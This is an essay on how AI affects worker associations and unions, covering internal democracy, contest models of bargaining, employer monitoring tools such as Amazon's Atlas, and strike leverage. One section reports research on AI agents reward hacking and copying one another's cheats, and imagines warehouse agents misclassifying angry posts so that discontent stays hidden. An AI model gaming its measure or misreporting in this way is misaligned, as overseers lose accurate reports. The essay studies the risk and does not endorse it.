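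Suppose each of the workers' 1,000 branches has a chair, a secretary, a treasurer and three stewards, or 6,000 posts in all. If AI replaces the secretaries and treasurers, 4,000 remain. With two-year terms and a new person each time, the 2,000 lost posts would have given 10,000 workers, one in ten, experience in office over ten years. Some of them would have been ready to take over if the employer fired the chair.

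But paperwork also keeps people from holding office. A parent who could never spend five hours a week on the accounts might manage one hour. The association should therefore keep the posts and automate most of the paperwork.

### Will the officers take over?

Keeping the posts doesn't guarantee that members control the people who hold them. In *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1970), a reprint of work from before the First World War, the sociologist Robert Michels argues that every large organization tends to fall under the control of its officers. He reasons that ten thousand people can't meet regularly to settle their business, so they choose delegates. The work then becomes too complicated for people picked by lot or in rotation, and the organization comes to rely on paid experts. Members see only summary reports, and their control becomes "purely fictitious."

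Michels knew his main example, Germany's Social Democratic Party, well because he had been a member from 1902 to 1907. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) criticizes his wider theory but accepts that professional officials tend to dominate large parties. It adds that workers who become full-time politicians usually stop being working class, so their interests may come to differ from those of the people they represent.

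The best-known counterexample is the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union with two political parties that competed for its offices. Lipset (1988) recalls that the union seemed to contradict Michels's "iron law of oligarchy." Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in the early 1950s for *Union Democracy* (1956). They surveyed 434 ordinary members in New York and found that printers with similar backgrounds behaved differently depending on the shop they worked in. This suggests that union democracy depends on members' surroundings as well as their character.

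One such union is enough to show that rule by officers is not inevitable, but not to show how other unions can avoid it. AcaWiki's *Union democracy* notes that the book credits many factors, including printers' status, their culture and the union's history, and that its simple correlations can't establish how much each one mattered. Although a new association can't copy the friendships of a close-knit trade, it can have an organized opposition like the printers', which always had a reason to look for the officers' mistakes and tell members about them.

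#### What AI gives officers and members

AI weakens Michels's claim that some methods of member control could work only on a very small scale. He describes leagues of Italian farm workers whose representative needed written authority signed by every member before beginning wage negotiations. Any member could also inspect the accounts at any time, partly to prevent mistrust and partly so that members would learn bookkeeping and could take over the leadership. Software could now collect 100,000 signatures in a day, and a member's own AI assistant can check the accounts of 1,000 branches and find the branch that pays three times as much as the others for printing.

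Officers would have powerful tools too. An incumbent president with access to members' questions and complaints could work out who was unhappy and send each one a different reassurance. A challenger without the membership list could not reach those members. Officers could also choose what the association's chatbot tells members about a disputed contract.

Leaders would also need fewer people to go along with them. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) warn in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let political leaders get around human checks. In an association, a treasurer who refuses to approve a suspicious payment is such a check. A president who wanted to misuse the money of 1,000 branches would have trouble fooling 1,000 treasurers, but might need to change only one instruction if a shared AI system did their work.

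If an association installs these tools without new rules, officers will probably gain more than members, because officers hold the records and decide who sees them. To counter this, the association could publish its accounts in a form that any member's assistant can read, and let every candidate message all members through a system that hides the members' names. It could also log every search of the membership records and give the log to an audit committee that includes the officers' opponents. The association would be wise to adopt these rules before the first election, since officers who already benefit from the tools will have less reason to agree to them. Even with these rules, assistants can't audit unrecorded conversations.

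### What can go wrong, and how to notice

AI can produce thousands of plausible membership applications for people who don't exist. A branch officer might use them to claim more delegates, and a recruiter might use them to meet a target. Dues make this expensive, since 1,000 invented members at $600 each would cost $600,000, but free memberships remove that expense. The signs are members nobody at work has met, groups of accounts that share a phone number or bank account, and a branch with more members than its workplace has employees.

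The simplest check is for a steward to meet each new member at work. At five minutes per person, a steward responsible for 33 workers would need less than three hours. Someone from another branch should then visit a random sample, in case the steward is inventing members. If 5% of members are fake, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% are fake, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance.

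AI may write a branch newsletter that goes out under the secretary's name without the secretary having read it. Two signs of this are that an officer can't answer a question about their own message and that fewer and fewer members reply. Each message should name a person who has read it and will answer replies.

An employer who received ten thousand letters used to know that many people cared enough to write, but one who suspects that AI wrote them all will learn little from the number. Five hundred workers who each speak to a manager in person may make a stronger impression.

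*Dependence on a supplier.* If AI does a branch's office work for $500 a year instead of $10,000, as in the earlier example, the supplier could raise its price almost twentyfold before the old way became cheaper, and even further if nobody remembered how to do the work. It could also withdraw the service during a strike. The association has become dependent if a branch can't list its members or pay a bill during an outage. The association can test this by having each branch work without the system for one week a year, using records exported and stored elsewhere.

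*Leaked membership records.* Every tool that holds a copy of the membership list is another place it can leak from. The first sign may be anti-union messages sent to addresses that members gave only to the association. The association can look for leaks by adding a few of its own email addresses to each supplier's copy, with different addresses for each supplier. If a stranger writes to one of them, the association knows which copy to investigate. It can limit the damage by keeping names and private conversations in the branches and sending the center only totals when those are enough.

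Members' AI agents may vote for them on questions the members haven't read. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 workers vote and 80% of them support a strike. If agents cast half of the 72,000 yes votes without consulting the members, only 36,000 people have decided to strike. The leaders may not find this out until the first morning of the strike. Possible signs are thousands of votes within minutes of the ballot opening, and turnout that rises while attendance at meetings falls. The association can also ask a random sample of voters what they voted on.

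In *AI and the Cost of Democratic Coordination*, Kosters warns against automating participation until "everyone feels represented and nobody feels responsible." He still sees a use for AI agents, because few people have time for meetings and those who attend are often unrepresentative. In 97 Massachusetts cities and towns, people at planning and zoning meetings were more likely than other residents to be older, male and homeowners. An agent could explain a proposal to a parent who has only ten minutes, though Kosters wants a person to confirm what the agent does. The association should require members to cast strike votes themselves, because an agent can't strike for them.

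### Dividing the work between members and AI

Before automating a job, a branch can ask whether its members would need the skill if the system failed or the employer fired their officers, and whether the job brings members together or lets them check on their officers. If not, AI can do it. Most jobs have some parts of each kind:

| Job | Give to AI | Keep for members |
|---|---|---|
| Dues and accounts | Record payments, follow up on expired cards, draft the monthly report | Approve spending, check the bank statement, explain the accounts at a meeting |
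| Minutes and notices | Draft and translate them | Correct and approve them |
| New members | Look for duplicates and missing details | Meet each person at work |
| Grievances | Find the contract clause and similar cases | Decide which cases to pursue and go to the meeting with the worker |
| Events | Book rooms and send reminders | Choose, plan and host them |
| Campaigns | Estimate costs and summarize proposals | Debate the demands, choose tactics and vote |
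| Training | Provide practice conversations | Coach new officers and talk over what went well or badly |

Han's findings support the last row, because the most active chapters she studied helped people reflect on their experience as well as teaching them technical skills. They also organized volunteers into teams with a specific goal, such as winning a campaign, whereas people could spend years on a standing committee without much focus. A branch that saves ten hours of paperwork a month could spend some of that time on such a team.

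The association should start measuring participation before it introduces the tools, so that it can tell whether anything has changed. Four measures are cheap to collect:

- **The share of members who hold office.** In the example it is 6%. The association should also count how many are in their first post, because the same 6,000 people could stay in office for decades. Officers could inflate the figure by inventing titles, so a post should count only if it comes with a real decision to make.
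- **Attendance.** The number of people who come for the first time says more about growth than the total does. The association should also compare the people who attend with the whole membership by shift, age and language.
- **Contested elections.** The association can count how many posts have at least two candidates and how often an incumbent loses. If nobody ever loses, members may be content, or challengers may have no way to reach them.
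- **Dues that members pay without deduction.** Payroll deduction and automatic renewal hide members who have lost interest. When a bank card expires, the association can record how many people enter a new one before they get a reminder.

The association could first give the tools to a random 500 of its 1,000 branches, then compare the two halves after a year. If the branches with AI hold more contested elections and bring in more new officers, they have probably used the saved time well. If their accounts are perfect but fewer people come to meetings, the association should return some of the work to members, even if that costs more.

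## Competing with an opponent staffed by AI

An association that divides its work well between members and AI can still lose to an opponent that also has AI. This is Kulveit's main argument against relying on personal AI representatives. He imagines that individuals have 60% of the world's capacity to pursue goals, companies and states have 20% each, and everyone then gets a loyal AI. Individuals' share would grow only if companies and states had no such AI, which seems very unlikely given how much money is going into AI.

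If everybody has AI, those with more money can run stronger versions of it. Kulveit gives the example of a person suing a large company. The company can already hire better lawyers, but people still do its thinking, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. He expects that chance to disappear when a cheap model has to argue against the most expensive one the company can run. Companies also lose information and time when they divide their thinking among many employees. AI could remove much of that loss, so companies may gain more from it than individuals do. Even if a company's AIs were no better than anyone else's, it could run more of them and have them share information and plans.

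Kulveit presents this as a bet rather than a finding. His research group tried to test how AIs of unequal strength bargain with each other, but ran short of money. He also thinks people are better off with AI representatives than without them.

*Agentic Inequality* distinguishes gaps in availability (whether someone has an agent at all), quality and quantity. It cites studies in which a stronger company agent consistently got better deals from a weaker consumer agent. Quantity may be the hardest gap to close. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, or 2,500 times what a worker pays for a $240 annual subscription.

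### Could ordinary people keep up?

One reply is that a better agent often makes little difference. *Agentic Inequality* suggests that falling prices and diminishing returns could give most people an agent that is good enough for many tasks. This argument is convincing when a worker wants to know whether a contract guarantees overtime pay, because a cheap agent can find the clause as well as an expensive one. It is less convincing for a negotiation, where the outcome depends on how good each side's agent is compared with the other's.

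Governments could also guarantee everyone a basic agent, which the paper calls "universal basic agency." They might run a public agent or subsidize private ones, perhaps with a legal duty to act only in the user's interest. That would close the gap in availability and narrow the gap in quality, but would not solve the workers' collective action problem.

A stronger reply is that people can pool their money. If each of the 100,000 workers paid $60, the association would have $6 million, enough to give ten people as much AI as the median OpenAI researcher uses. Its bargaining committee could then run the same model as the employer. Kulveit's argument applies to people whom AI represents individually. An association is an organization with its own goals, and its AIs can work together too. But the association can buy AI only after persuading its members to pay.

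### A contest between the workers and their employer

In the original example, $60 million gave the workers a 60% chance of winning, whatever the employer did. A more realistic model lets the employer respond. In one that goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose the workers spend x dollars and the employer spends y, and let a and b be the amounts of effort that a dollar buys each of them. The workers' chance of winning is

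p = ax/(ax + by).

Let V_e be the employer's stake, the $200 million that the raise would cost it. Let V_w be the stake that whoever decides on the workers' spending takes into account. Each side keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected gain:

V_w × aby/(ax + by)² = 1 and V_e × abx/(ax + by)² = 1.

Together these give x/y = V_w/V_e, which means that the two sides spend in proportion to their stakes. The workers' chance is therefore

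p = aV_w/(aV_w + bV_e).

If the workers decide separately, each considers only their own $2,000 and stops giving when another dollar would return less than a dollar to them personally. V_w is then $2,000, and with equally effective spending the workers win about 0.001% of the time. All 100,000 workers would contribute a total of two cents, and the employer would need only about $2,000 to defeat them. Like the 1.2 cents in the original example, these figures assume that people act only out of self-interest.

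If the association can bind everyone to a common decision, V_w rises to $200 million and the chance of winning rises to 50%. Each side spends $50 million. Each worker pays $500 for a raise with an expected value of $1,000.

If AI makes each dollar the employer spends four times as effective and the association uses no AI, the workers' chance of winning falls to 20%, and each side spends $32 million. Each worker pays $320 for an expected benefit of $400, so the whole workforce has an expected net gain of $8 million from the campaign. That is less than the $29 million it would cost to sign everyone up by even the cheapest method in the earlier comparison, so the association would have to spread that cost over several campaigns.

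Keeping dues at $600 would be even worse. If the employer spent $40 million with the same fourfold advantage, the workers' $60 million would give them a 27% chance of winning, so each would pay $600 for an expected benefit of $545.

If AI increases what each side's money buys by the same proportion, a and b rise together, and neither the chance of winning nor the amount each side spends changes. Both sides produce more letters, forecasts and legal filings.

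#### How large could the employer's advantage be?

The formula for organizing costs gives a rough estimate of how much further an employer's money goes with AI. If AI does half of the employer's work at a tenth of the cost, the money goes 1.8 times as far. At that same tenth of the cost, AI would have to do five-sixths of the work for the money to go four times as far, and all of the work for it to go ten times as far.

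| Workers | Employer | Workers' chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone, without AI | No AI | 0.001% |
| Each decides alone, with AI that makes their money go ten times as far | No AI | 0.01% |
| 1,000 branches of 100 that each decide alone, without AI | No AI | 0.1% |
| United, without AI | No AI | 50% |
| United, without AI | AI does half the work | 35% |
| United, without AI | AI does five-sixths of the work | 20% |
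| United, without AI | AI does all the work | 9% |
| United, AI does half the work | AI does all the work | 15% |
| United, AI does all the work | AI does all the work | 50% |

Uniting the workers matters far more than giving them AI. But a united association that has people do half its work still usually loses to an employer that has automated everything. Volunteers may be the association's best answer. The 1990s drive that relied on workers to recruit one another cost about a tenth as much per worker as a staff-intensive drive. If volunteers could cut the cost of the whole campaign that much, they would offset even a tenfold advantage. So far, the evidence for such savings covers only recruitment.

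#### What the model assumes

The model assumes that doubling effort makes it count twice as much. Under that assumption, if an employer with a fourfold advantage spends as much as the workers, the workers have a 20% chance of winning. In some contests, however, a small lead is decisive. The workers' chance would fall to 6% if the outcome depended on the square of each side's effort, and rise to 33% if it depended on the square root.

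In this model, both sides also care only about money, know each other's costs, choose their spending at the same time and can raise whatever they need. The last assumption favors the workers, many of whom would struggle to raise $500 in advance. The two sides also have equal stakes, although an employer might fear that a union victory at one site would encourage workers at others. If that fear doubled the employer's stake to $400 million, a united workforce without AI would win a third of the time instead of half.

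The model may overstate the employer's advantage. It treats all effort as something money can buy, but an employer may be unable to buy anything as persuasive as a trusted coworker. It also leaves out strikes, which can force an employer to give in even if it spends more on its campaign.

### What employers spend to avoid unions

Poydock and colleagues estimate that US employers spend about $1.7 billion a year on law firms and consultants to avoid unions. Employers must report deals with consultants who try to persuade workers, but the law exempts "advice," and many employers do not file. In 2024, 153 employers filed reports, while workers filed more than 3,200 petitions for union elections. The researchers therefore estimated most of the spending indirectly.

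The researchers began with the six law firms that each handled at least 1.5% of the cases at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that runs union elections. They multiplied each firm's revenue by the share of its lawyers in the labor practice, then halved the result because many of those lawyers also do other work. This gave a total of $282 million. The six firms handled 19.1% of the cases, so the researchers divided the total by that share to get $1.48 billion for all firms. An older estimate of spending on consultants, adjusted for inflation, came to $442 million. They assumed half of this went to lawyers they had already counted, and added the other $221 million.

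The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that other firms earn as much per case as these six, which include some of the most expensive in the country. If the others earned half as much, the total would be about $1.1 billion. The figure also counts everything the labor practices earn, including fees for ordinary contract negotiations with unions that employers have long accepted. But it leaves out what employers spend on their own staff and on programs that use surveys and monitoring to detect discontent early. It therefore gives a rough idea of the size of the industry, but not of how much employers spend to defeat a typical organizing drive.

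The reports that employers do file are more reliable, though incomplete. Amazon paid consultants $26.6 million in 2025, more than ten times as much as the next company on the researchers' list of selected employers. Amazon told Munis (2026), in *Labor union participation is on the rise*, that outside groups mislead and intimidate its workers and that its experts share objective facts. One of the researchers, Teke Wiggin, told Munis that employers could often pay for a decent first contract with the money they spend on consultants and lawyers. That seems doubtful for the money Amazon spent on consultants, which is less than 3% of the more than $1 billion a year it says it invests in higher pay and lower health costs for its US warehouse and transportation staff.

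### Amazon's Atlas and other monitoring tools

Documents from a Canadian labor case describe how Amazon uses software to judge where workers may organize. Unifor, the union that represents workers at an Amazon warehouse in Delta, British Columbia, wanted to use the company's training materials for managers as evidence. The province's labor board refused because the union's complaints had not mentioned training (Sagan, 2026, *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity*). Unifor later gave the documents to journalists.

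An appendix describes Atlas, a model that combines "hundreds of data points" about each site. *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026) lists injuries, staff turnover, the local minimum wage, the temperature in the building and union activity nearby among them. Atlas also uses AI to pick out common themes in posts on Reddit and on Amazon's internal message board. When managers notice organizing, they record it with a severity score. Signing union cards and taking demands to a manager as a group both count as "high severity."

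Atlas then gives each site a score from 100 to 900, with lower scores indicating higher risk, and places it in one of five tiers. Tier 1 means activity is "imminent," and Tier 5 means there is no apparent risk. Breese (2026), in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses*, reports that 16 sites in the United States, Canada and Britain were in Tier 1. At one of them, on Staten Island, the main complaints were about bathroom breaks, rest breaks, equipment, management and temperature. Amazon considered the risk at four Tier 1 sites serious enough to justify a "rapid response" team.

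Amazon denies that Atlas surveils individuals. A spokesperson told Breese that the tool works only at the building level and does not track anyone's opinions or union membership. The company says it uses the tool to find out where workers need more support and to deal with the issues they raise.

The documents are consistent with the claim that Atlas scores sites and not people. But the same training materials instruct managers to find "informal leaders" who influence their coworkers, to talk to these leaders often, and to encourage them to share the company's facts about unions. Amazon could use Atlas to identify which building to worry about, and managers could then find the informal leaders there. The materials also forbid managers to threaten, interrogate or spy on workers, and Amazon says it has followed the law.

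If Atlas leads Amazon to fix the air conditioning, the workers benefit without paying dues. But an employer that cheaply resolves the most annoying grievances also weakens the case for joining a union, while wages stay the same. Managers are told in the documents that a higher score is "better," and a site's score can rise either because conditions improve or because workers stop organizing.

Nobody outside Amazon has published evidence of how well Atlas predicts organizing. The rankings date from 2024, and some of the Tier 1 sites were obvious choices. Workers at the Coventry warehouse in England had gone on strike in 2023, and their union lost a recognition vote by only 28 votes. Tier 2 would be a better test because it covers sites with possible early signs of organizing, such as a sudden increase in complaints. Outsiders would need to know how many of those sites later had a campaign,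 compared with similar sites that Atlas rated safe.

#### Other employers

Whole Foods, which Amazon owns, reportedly mapped the risk of unionization at its stores using more than two dozen measures, including racial diversity and distance from a union office. *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) also cites a report that the meal-kit company HelloFresh tracked social media posts about its workers' union campaign and reported them as spam. In an earlier memo, Amazon staff asked for money to map about 40 data sets, including the presence of local unions and the flow of union grants, according to an article on the website of Rutgers University's labor school.

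Some of the monitoring targets individuals. EPIC, an American privacy organization, says consultants compiled files on hospital employees to score their union risk. The files described people as "lazy" or "money-oriented" and included details of their families and finances. AI could make such files much cheaper to produce by assembling them from public records and old messages.

Frerick and colleagues cite surveys in which union organizers reported electronic surveillance in 14% of elections in 1999 and 32% in 2021. These figures come from only one side of the dispute. The second survey also predates most current AI tools, so the increase is better evidence about cameras and tracking software than about AI.

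*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 142 documents about union campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. The title lists the tactics the researchers found at all three. "Spacing" means using technology to keep workers apart, for example through schedules, and "screaming" means flooding them with anti-union messages through apps they need for work. "Scabbing" means using technology to replace workers' labor. The researchers are labor organizers, one of whom took part in the Boston University campaign, and they did not look for the employers' side. The study is useful as a list of tactics to watch for, but it can't show how common they are or how well they work.

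Keeping workers apart may do the most lasting damage to an association, which needs them to know one another. Employers can have this effect without intending it. Fairwork, a research project at Oxford, found that AI and robotics had left workers in Amazon warehouses feeling more isolated.

### Using AI and being staffed by it

All these employers still have people in charge. Amazon uses software to rank the warehouses, but the members of its response team travel to them in person, and the company pays human consultants to talk to workers. Morgan Lewis' *How AI Will Fundamentally Reshape Work in Labor Relations* (2026) advises employers to keep senior people in control of any AI they use in labor relations. The law firm, whose clients include Amazon, recommends AI for comparing contracts and summarizing proposals, but warns that using it to analyze workers' morale from company messages may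 count as illegal surveillance. It also says AI will not replace labor negotiators or company lawyers. A law firm has an interest in saying so, but its advice suggests that employers are still using AI to help their staff.

How much of that staff a company could replace depends on what agents can do without help. OpenAI estimates that when it gave its agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they finished 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring AI model training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

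These rates are high enough to save an employee a lot of work but too low to replace the employee. If a job consists of five tasks in a row and agents succeed at each 46% of the time, they complete the whole job only 2% of the time. At 79%, they complete it 31% of the time. A person who checks each step can correct failures before they affect later steps. Agents can also check and repeat their own work, which would raise these figures. Because of this, and because the success rate on the research tasks doubled in seven months, an association should not base its plans on the October numbers.

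OpenAI's figures also describe AI research, not labor relations. Reading forums for signs of discontent is probably closer to monitoring a training run than to writing difficult code, so an employer may already be able to automate it. Negotiating a contract with people who are considering a strike is a different kind of work, and we can infer little about it from the figures.

#### Do AI agents stay loyal to the organization?

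A company staffed by AI would have an important advantage if its agents all worked for its goals. They lack a human employee's reasons to shirk, but they can satisfy a performance measure without doing the work it is supposed to reflect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this behavior spreads, using 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

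AI agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. They were almost as likely to copy a cheat that had been rejected, and they kept cheating in new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Suppose an employer has one AI agent at each warehouse and rewards it for a better labor score. An agent might learn to raise its score by classifying angry posts as neutral, and others might copy it. The warehouses would look calm to headquarters until the workers walked out. Human managers also hide bad news, but they have to learn how from one another, and some would refuse to do it or would report it.

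Agents can also fail together without cheating. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) argues that agents often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them does not necessarily add independent judgment. For example, a thousand copies of one model may all misread the same sarcastic post. An employer therefore gains less from having many agents than it would if they judged independently. In Liu's simulations and tests, agents that imitated human teams also often did worse than agents that shared a record of the work.

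Workers can't rely on these weaknesses, because an employer can redesign its agents' shared record or replace all its agents in a day, which an association can't do with its members. The association's own agents may also cheat, so it should check samples of their work and avoid letting them see one another's shortcuts.

For now, employers are closer to the rows of the table where AI does half the work or less than to the rows where it does everything. A united association has a reasonable chance against them. Whether it keeps that chance depends partly on how quickly the association adopts the same tools.

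### Defenses an association can adopt now

The association can move its organizing conversations off the employer's message board and public forums, and hold the most sensitive ones in person. Workers who have never met would then lose an easy way to find each other. As a compromise, the association can leave general complaints in public, where they may attract other workers, and keep names and plans private.

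It can also prepare workers for the employer's arguments. The Amazon documents tell managers to mention that members must pay dues and that union representatives might visit them at home. If organizers explain the dues and promise not to make unwanted visits before managers bring these up, the warnings should have less effect.

Leaked rankings can help unions as well as employers. In *Amazon's Organizing Map*, Press (2026) suggests that unions study the list of sites that worried Amazon. At one warehouse in New York State, for example, workers had complained about pay, time off in bad weather and shortages of scanners and batteries. The list is two years old, so organizers would need to confirm that these problems still exist, but that takes less work than searching every site for grievances.

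If the association suspects that managers are separating its supporters, it can also check work schedules, comparing changes to supporters' shifts with changes to other workers' shifts. If 40 of 100 known supporters were moved in a month, compared with 10 of 100 similar workers, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The association would still have to rule out ordinary reasons, such as supporters working in a department that was closing.

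EPIC suggests using the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a US law on reports about individuals, against union avoidance firms and the employers that hire them. The law probably fits the files on hospital workers better than it fits Atlas, because Amazon runs Atlas itself and uses it to score buildings. This approach could also be slow, since workers first have to suspect that a file exists.

### Defenses that need a law

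An association can't do much by itself about data that an employer collects from its own cameras, scanners and schedules. EPIC wants US states to restrict what employers may collect, limit automated decisions about workers and let workers sue over surveillance. It also wants Congress to further limit workplace surveillance and the NLRB to require employers to disclose all of their surveillance. Disclosure would help even without a ban, because workers can't avoid a system they don't know about. But it might also frighten them more, so it works best with a penalty for misuse.

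| Employer's tactic | What the association can do | What needs a law or a ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Reading posts and messages | Keep names and plans in channels it controls | Limits on collection and a duty to disclose |
| Compiling files on individuals | Request the files under existing law | A clear right to sue |
| Keeping supporters apart | Compare their schedules with other workers' | Limits on automated scheduling |
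| Hiring people to dilute support | Recruit new employees as soon as they start | Recognition of the union as a remedy |
| Delaying the first contract | Keep members active and save for a long dispute | Arbitration of the contract |
| Running more or better AI | Pool money for a shared system | A public agent or subsidies |

iNFOnews' *Amazon’s bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers’ unionization rejected* reports that British Columbia's labor board found Amazon had deliberately hired more people in Delta to dilute support for the union. If 600 of 1,000 workers support a union and the employer hires 300 people who have not joined, support falls from 60% to 46%. AI that finds, interviews and schedules new staff could make this tactic faster and cheaper, but the law can make it backfire. In July 2025 the board responded to Amazon's hiring by recognizing the union without a vote.

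In August 2026 the board also ordered arbitration, in which an outsider settles the terms of a first contract if the two sides can't agree. This removes most of what an employer gains by delaying. In the United States, Amazon workers on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022, but the NLRB didn't order the company to bargain with them until 2026.

Even in British Columbia, the outcome is uncertain. Some Delta employees have applied to remove the union, and Amazon wants the board to deal with their application before the arbitration. Law of Work's *The Odyssey* reports that the employees have voted, but the board has sealed the ballots while it considers whether Amazon's illegal acts should block the application. An employer that can pay for many more legal steps can still use them to cause delay.

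Kulveit, too, thinks that personal AIs are not enough and that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. But a law that restrains employers is itself a collective good for workers, while each employer has a large stake in stopping it. Existing unions are therefore in a better position to campaign for such a law than the unorganized workers who need it most.

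## Securing something the opponent needs

Unions can campaign for such a law because employers need union members' work and politicians need their votes. An association with 100,000 members, honest accounts and the best AI has no leverage if its opponent needs nothing its members provide.

### How long each side can hold out

In a strike, the employer loses money every day, and it is better off giving in if it expects to lose more than the raise would cost. The workers lose wages, and they are better off returning to work if they expect to lose more than they could win.

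Which side reaches its limit first depends on how much of the work the employer can get done without the strikers. Let r be what one worker's output brings in per day after the cost of materials, w the daily wage, and a the share of the work that AI can do. If AI costs a tenth as much as people for the same work, a strike by N workers costs the employer

L = N × [(1 − a)r − (1 − 0.1a)w]

per day. The first term is lost revenue, and the second is the wages the employer saves, minus what it spends on AI.

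Suppose r is $500 and w is $200. The 100,000 workers reach their limit after ten days, when each has lost $2,000 in wages, the full value of the raise. The employer reaches its limit after losing $200 million.

| Share of the work AI can do | Revenue lost per day | Wages saved per day, minus AI costs | Employer's net loss per day | Days until it has lost $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million | 7 |
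| 50% | $25 million | $19 million | $6 million | 33 |
| 90% | $5 million | $18.2 million | None (it gains $13.2 million) | Never |

Without AI, the employer reaches its limit before the workers do, so a believable threat to strike may be enough. The Nation's *The Case for More Strikes* describes how some 340,000 Teamsters prepared to strike at UPS and won a deal a week before the deadline. When AI can do half the work, the workers would have to hold out for 33 days to win a raise worth ten days' pay. Once AI can do more than 62.5% of the work, the employer makes money from the strike, so the workers lose their leverage well before AI can do the whole job.

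However, an employer that could already do 90% of the work with AI would lay off most of its workers before any strike. Suppose it keeps only the 10,000 people whose work AI can't do, and it can't sell anything without them. If they strike, it loses $50 million in revenue a day and saves only $2 million in wages. Giving them the raise would cost $20 million, less than half a day's losses. An association should therefore find out which tasks the rest of the business depends on, as well as how much of the work AI can do. The 90,000 people who were laid off would benefit only if the other 10,000 were willing to strike for them too.

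Workers may also give up before the ten days are over. Strike pay helps those without savings, but strikers can lose more than wages. OPB's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026) reports that staff of the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, went on strike against it in 2026, and that the staff's own union said the strikers had lost their health insurance.

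A strike can speed up automation. US employers may hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay, but Gantt explains in *Automation as Retaliation* that it is unclear whether they may permanently give the strikers' jobs to machines. He proposes that regulators presume such automation to be unlawful retaliation unless the employer proves a legitimate business reason. This would help in some cases, but an employer could avoid the presumption by automating the jobs before the strike.

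### The gradual disempowerment argument

The same reasoning may apply to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed human participation. Companies needed workers and customers, while states needed taxes, soldiers, officials and enough public consent to govern. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, institutions could stop serving them without anyone seizing power. People would then find it harder to regain influence by voting or bargaining.

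*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to states that live on oil revenue and have less reason to look after their citizens. The comparison is only partly convincing. The paper states that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia better supports the narrower claim that a government with its own income can treat citizens fairly well while giving them little say. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

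In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that people would still own capital after wages disappeared, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. Davidson adds that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers and strong reasons not to lose control. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands, and guesses that this is ten times as likely as everyone losing power to AI that does what its developers intend.

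If Davidson is right, this is little comfort to the 100,000 workers. Most of them own too little capital to live on, and they would lose their leverage whether power passed to AI systems or to shareholders. Income from taxes or shares would also depend on the state continuing to collect the taxes and protect small owners.

Voters might object long before then. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asks what would stop a politician from winning office by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues to AI gods. Probably nothing would, as long as elections are fair and officials obey the winner. But politicians often leave harmful systems in place, and voters may not agree on a remedy.

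Davidson also argues that because the process is gradual, people will understand it better later and can use powerful AI to respond. This is a good reason not to settle every detail now, but a weaker one for workers to wait, because they may have less to bargain with by the time they understand the problem.

### What people can withhold besides ordinary work

| Source of leverage | Who is organized | What they can withhold | How free riding returns |
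|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs AI can't yet do | Dockworkers and actors; few AI engineers | Work | People who keep working get the same terms |
| Votes | Unions and other campaign groups | Votes and volunteers' time | A new law also protects people who stayed home |
| Purchases | Very few people | Money | One buyer's sacrifice makes no noticeable difference |
| Data and creative work | Some writers, journalists and actors | Permission and future work | Outsiders benefit from higher prices and can undercut them |
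| Legal rights | Mostly workers with a union contract | Consent to a change, or settlement of a lawsuit | One person pays for a case that sets a rule for all |

#### Jobs that AI cannot yet do

In the 1960s, dockworkers on the US West Coast used this leverage to win a share of the gains from new machinery in exchange for accepting it. According to Fortune (2023), they won a pension fund that let some of them retire early, and those who stayed got higher wages, job security and a 35-hour week. They could do this because they were a small, united workforce that controlled the ports. The agreement did much less for people who might have become dockworkers later.

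AI researchers and engineers are also scarce. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, notes that Google employees pressured the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a US military project, but cites evidence that their resistance to military work has since weakened. An engineer who refuses a project risks their career for a benefit that everyone shares. AI now does part of these engineers' work too, so other workers should not count on them for long.

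#### Votes and purchases

A vote still counts as much when AI gets better. The 100,000 workers would have little influence if they were spread evenly over the 435 US House districts, about 230 in each. But if 20,000 lived in a district that a candidate won by 6,000 votes, 3,001 of them could have changed the result by switching sides. An association can tell its members how candidates voted on AI laws and help them get to the polls. Members may still stay home because one vote rarely decides an election, but voting is a much smaller sacrifice than striking.

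Unions have had some success with state governments. The Communications Workers of America reports that California's governor signed several bills it had supported to protect workers from invasive surveillance and replacement by AI. The union calls this a win, but its announcement can't show whether the bills would have passed without the union's support. Progress in Congress has been slower. In Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, Lauren McFerran, who leads a technology institute for the AFL-CIO, blames large lobbying budgets.

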